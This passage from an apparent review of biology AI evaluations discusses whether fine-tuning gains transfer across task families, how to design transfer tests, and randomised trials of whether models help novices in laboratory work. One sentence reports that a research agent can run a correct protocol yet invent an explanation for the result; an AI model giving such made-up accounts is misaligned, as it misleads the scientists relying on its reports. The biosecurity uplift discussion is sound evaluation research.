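On average, a model gained 13.7 points on the family it had trained on and 0.1 points on the others. The abstract nevertheless says that these specialist models "consistently outperform their base models on previously unseen tasks". Of the 49 scores on unseen families, 29 rose, 19 fell and one stayed the same. Of the 29 rises, 17 were in three families where the original model scored between 45% and 50%, about what tossing a coin would give, and none of those 17 took a model above 53%. In the other five families, 12 scores rose and 18 fell. The paper's discussion fits these results better, as it says that most of the trained models were prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during further training.

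A few of the gains were large. Training on questions about genes affected by blocking a drug's target raised the score on questions about genes in different parts of a tumour from 71.0% to 90.8%. Both sets include questions about which of two genes changes, so the two tasks are fairly similar. Training on drug pathways raised the score on protein sites from 70.0% to 84.4%, which is harder to explain by similarity between the tasks.

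Training on a broader set of questions did not make the gains carry over. Bigaud and colleagues also trained a model on seven question families together and held out the questions about protein sites. Its scores rose on all seven training families but fell from 70.0% to 55.5% on the held-out one. With 376 test questions, that drop is too large to be chance. The score of a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, fell from 78.3% to 71.9%.

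Newer studies of biology models suggest that the training method affects transfer. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) compares training stages on tasks about DNA, gene activity and proteins, with some test data from outside the training domain. Supervised fine-tuning raised scores on familiar data but reduced generalisation to data from outside that domain. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss if earlier training had prepared the model well. New diseases or species within a known task are closer to the training data than a new family of tasks would be, so this result does not show whether skills carry over between families.

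Other results are more favourable. *PertMind* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how cells respond to changes such as switching off a gene. The model also succeeded on tasks that reversed the question, required another type of answer or concerned a different biological scale. Biohub's *Reasoning with cells* reports that its model rBio got better at predicting the effects of switching genes on or off after learning which genes tend to be active together. The two tasks differ but draw on much of the same biology.

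Studies of agents outside biology show a similar range of results. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports large gains in the training environment and usually modest ones elsewhere. After training on a grid-world game, its 7-billion-parameter models lost an average of 3.2 points in other environments, and their score in a simulated shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. In *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), training based on 20 tasks raised the success rate on 179 tasks from other families from 54.3% to 62.9%. The overall averages imply that success on the 20 target tasks rose from about 26% to 86%, about seven times the gain on the other tasks.

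### How to test for transfer

An evaluator should choose the test families before seeing any results and report all of them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that evaluators can pick which benchmarks to report. In the OwkinZero results, for example, the model trained on drug targets improved by an average of 4.5 points on three unseen families (tumour and healthy tissue, gene signatures, and drug pathways). Someone who reported only those three could claim broad transfer, although the average over all seven unseen families fell by 2.7 points.

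Hsu and colleagues tested three of LAB-Bench's eight task families. Some of the other five need images or web search, which would be a good reason to leave them out. Nothing suggests that they chose the three after seeing the results, but a plan published beforehand would remove the doubt.

The held-out families also have to differ enough from the training data to count as new tasks. Questions about figures in papers are only a slightly different task for a model trained on questions about tables in papers. An evaluator using LABBench2 could train on the literature families and hold out protocols, sequences and cloning together. Any family that developers use to choose training settings no longer counts as held out, even if none of its questions appear in the training data.

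A control model should start from the same base and train on unrelated questions, with the same answer format, token limit and amount of computation. The part of the gain that comes from biology is then

biology effect = score after biology training − score after control training

with both scores measured on the held-out families. Suppose the base model scores 30%, a copy trained on history questions scores 38%, and a copy trained on biology scores 42%. The total gain is 12 points, but only 4 of them come from the biology data. *GlyphBench* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind, testing a base model and copies trained on games, mathematics or code on identical reasoning problems.

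For a claim about new families, the sample size is the number of families tested, not the number of questions. If the changes on F held-out families have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is s / √F. The best OwkinZero specialist improved by an average of 4.1 points on seven unseen families, with a standard deviation of 7.6, so the 95% interval for the average change runs from about −3 to +11 points.

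Splitting the same families in different ways does not remove this limit. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) studies controllers that decide when an agent should act and when it should step back. The paper divides 82 families in 120 ways, but notes that the variation between these splits describes sensitivity to the split, not the wider population of families. When tested on 89 new families, the unchanged controllers had an average effect of zero, with a standard error of 0.0003.

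## Do benchmark scores predict how much a model helps in the laboratory?

Nobody yet knows how well a model's benchmark scores predict how much it helps in the laboratory. In the largest trial so far, novices using models that had outscored most experts on a virology test completed the main laboratory tasks no more often than novices using only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a large benefit, and newer models may help more. Psychologists use the term predictive validity for how well a test score forecasts an outcome outside the test, such as job performance. For a biology benchmark, the relevant outcome is whether experiments work better when people use the model.

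### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by the research group Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing cells, cloning, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no protocols, and staff gave no technical help. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

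The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hong and colleagues chose them for their scores on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and cloning questions. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four people with models achieved this, compared with five without. The ratio in the table is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

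| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

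For every task except cell culture, the percentages follow from the published ratios and differences. The interval in the last row is so wide that models could have had any effect from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

Cell culture shows the clearest sign of a benefit. People with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. But this was one of several comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple testing. The difference among all participants narrowly missed significance.

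In an unplanned analysis that pooled the five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers also tracked 22 stages within the tasks, and a higher share of participants with models than without completed each stage except the final stage of cloning. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on cloning questions.

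On the core tasks, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had expected success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. Both figures were far too high, but their ratio, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval, so the result does not rule out the relative benefit the forecasters expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

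### Novices at a computer

A trial without laboratory work can show how much of the difficulty comes from manual skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten people from non-technical backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer tasks, and most completed one task in one condition. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in Active Site's trial.

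Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4, after adjustment for differences between people and questions. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. The comparison with experts is rough, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The written results also depend on just ten people, however many questions they answered.

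Novices using models often scored lower than the models alone. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using models scored 42.2%. On a molecular biology test, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices using models scored higher than the best model alone (27.8% against 21.1%), but a few participants had found questions from that test online.

Models therefore helped novices much more with questions than with experiments. The 3.4-fold gain in accuracy is larger than the upper end of Active Site's pooled interval, 2.62. The two trials had different participants, tasks and time limits, so manual work may not explain the whole difference. But the results suggest that a large gain on benchmark questions can come with a much smaller gain in the laboratory.

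### Why good advice may not produce a good experiment

Some skills are hard to learn from text. A novice may know that cells need sterile handling and still contaminate them, or may not recognise unhealthy cells under a microscope. A video can show a hand movement that a written answer can only describe, and in Active Site's trial both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

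The user also has to ask the right question. An expert might tell a model which cells are failing, what they look like and what has already changed, while a novice might ask only why the cells are dying. Benchmark questions usually come from experts who know which details matter. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a picture can show details that a novice would not think to mention.

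OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that images and charts selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday laboratory results. The company's BioBasicsBench, released in November 2026, therefore tests models on 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. This should make the questions more like those that arise in a laboratory, but the scores will still not show whether a novice can describe a problem to the model.

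Novices also have trouble judging answers. In the computer trial, participants with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely confident. About 83% tried to verify the models' output, but checking helps only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues found that deferring more to models was associated with better scores. This makes sense when the model is more accurate than the user, but it also leads users to accept the model's errors.

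Wrong advice may have been a serious problem in Active Site's cloning task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the conversations and notebooks of the 77 participants who could use models. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the correct pieces of DNA, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of the 77 completed the task.

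The success rate at the physical stage could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than the 21% it would be if all 56 had started with a workable plan. It may be lower for novices in general, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The counts show that many attempts were bound to fail before laboratory work began, but they cover only the group with models, so they do not show whether the internet group planned any better.

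Part of the gap therefore comes from what the benchmarks tested. Choosing DNA pieces is a computer task, so a benchmark could test it directly. LAB-Bench's cloning questions did not require a complete plan, so a good score on them was weak evidence that a model could produce one. A more complete cloning benchmark might have predicted this failure.

### Many steps must all succeed

Even small error rates matter in a long procedure. If a procedure has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is

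P(all succeed) = pⁿ

If a model gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it will get the whole procedure right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 90% per step, the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. A difference of nine percentage points on single questions can become a difference of 55 points on a complete procedure.

A model may also help with many steps of a procedure but hardly change how often the whole procedure succeeds, because one difficult step limits it. Suppose nine steps each succeed 95% of the time and the tenth, which requires practised manual skill, succeeds 20% of the time. The whole procedure then works in about 13% of attempts. If a model raises the nine easier steps to 99%, the total rises only to about 18%. If training raises the difficult step to 60% instead, the total rises to about 38%. This could explain how participants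 with models got further through most tasks without completing the core tasks more often.

Steps in real laboratory work are rarely independent. In Active Site's trial, only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about 2.8% of the group with models and 2.2% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. That is only nine people, but the rates were probably higher because some participants were more skilled or careful at everything.

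If a scientist notices every failed step and can repeat it once, the chance of success at each step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the ten-step procedure succeeds about 98% of the time. If the scientist notices only half of the failures, the procedure succeeds 77% of the time. A test that allows one answer and no correction could therefore underestimate how useful a model is to someone who can repeat an experiment and report the result to the model.

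### Experiments in which the model sees the results

In late 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio tested GPT-5 with this kind of feedback, having it suggest changes to a standard, harmless cloning protocol. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes how human scientists carried out each version and gave the model the results, and the model then proposed new changes. After several rounds, the protocol was 79 times as efficient as the original.

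This is good evidence that a model can improve a real protocol when skilled people do the manual work. Benchmark scores would probably not have predicted such a large gain. OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra still falls short of the expert threshold on the open-answer version of ProtocolQA, so GPT-5 very likely did too. But the 79-fold gain is for one protocol, and it is measured against the original protocol, not against what human scientists could have achieved in the same number of rounds. There is also no uncertainty interval for how GPT-5 would do on other protocols.

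The DNA assembly experiment in *ABC-Bench* links a benchmark score to a laboratory result more directly. The researchers chose o4-mini-high partly because it had done well on their robot-programming task. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, photographs of the robot and the positions of the materials, and the model calculated the volumes itself. The assembly succeeded, which is consistent with the model's high score, but the experiment had no low-scoring model for comparison, so it is unclear whether the score predicts success.

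Newer systems require less manual work. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran programs for a robot and laboratory instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench. If equipment like this becomes common, a model's ability to write working programs will matter more, and novices' manual skill less.

Models also have to learn from results, and earlier studies disagreed about whether they do. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested this on experiments to find genes with a particular effect. It compared models that saw only their earlier choices with models that also saw which of those choices had succeeded. Several families of models benefited from seeing the results. Most protocol benchmarks do not measure this ability.

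A model can be wrong about why an experiment succeeded. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can run a correct protocol, obtain a real measurement and still invent an explanation for it. The efficiency measurement showed that GPT-5's changes to the protocol worked, but it could not alone show why.

### Are the trials too small and too old?

Critics of the laboratory trial make a strong argument that its sample was too small. Hong and colleagues designed it assuming that models would raise success on the core tasks from 18.8% to 40.4%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that models do not help, although the pooled analysis makes a very large average benefit unlikely for the models and users tested. Earlier public laboratory studies were even smaller, with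 ten participants or fewer.

The age of the models also matters. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and developers have since released several generations of models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes in the 2025 conversations and coped better with poorly written prompts, so a larger benefit is more likely today. But the benefit also depends on how novices would have acted on the better advice, and nobody can tell that from the old conversations.

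Some evidence suggests that the gap between computer work and laboratory work has persisted. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory. This could be true even if the models' advice is excellent, because cells take the same time to grow and a machine can run only so many samples a day.

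Trials will always lag somewhat behind new models, but they may not have to be so slow. METR reports that Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. A trial can therefore cost less than building a benchmark. But an evaluator can run a finished benchmark on a new model cheaply, whereas another trial needs new participants and more weeks in the laboratory.

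### What study would settle the question?

Repeating Active Site's trial with newer models would show whether those models help, but not whether benchmark scores predict how much they help, because all the models in that trial were strong and participants could switch between them. To test that, researchers need to randomly assign people to models with clearly different scores or to no model, then compare the scores with the laboratory results.

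The number of models matters as much as the number of people. With eight models, a correlation between benchmark score and laboratory benefit would have to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Each group also has to be large enough to measure the benefit. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 30%, a study needs about 290 people per group. Researchers could reduce this number by using shorter tasks, giving partial credit and letting each person try several tasks with different models.

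A cheaper study could first test whether benchmark scores predict the quality of written protocols. Ten models could each write protocols for the same 20 harmless experiments, and trained technicians could follow each protocol exactly without knowing which model wrote it. Running each protocol three times would take 600 experiments. If benchmark scores predicted protocol quality but not how much novices benefited, the likely causes would be the questions novices asked, their judgement or their manual skill.

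The benchmark also has to predict how much a model helps in the laboratory better than simpler measures do, since newer models tend to do better on nearly everything. Researchers should check whether the biology score improves a prediction based on release date and an average of non-biology scores. They should publish their predictions before the experiments begin, and then test the same formula on new models and tasks.
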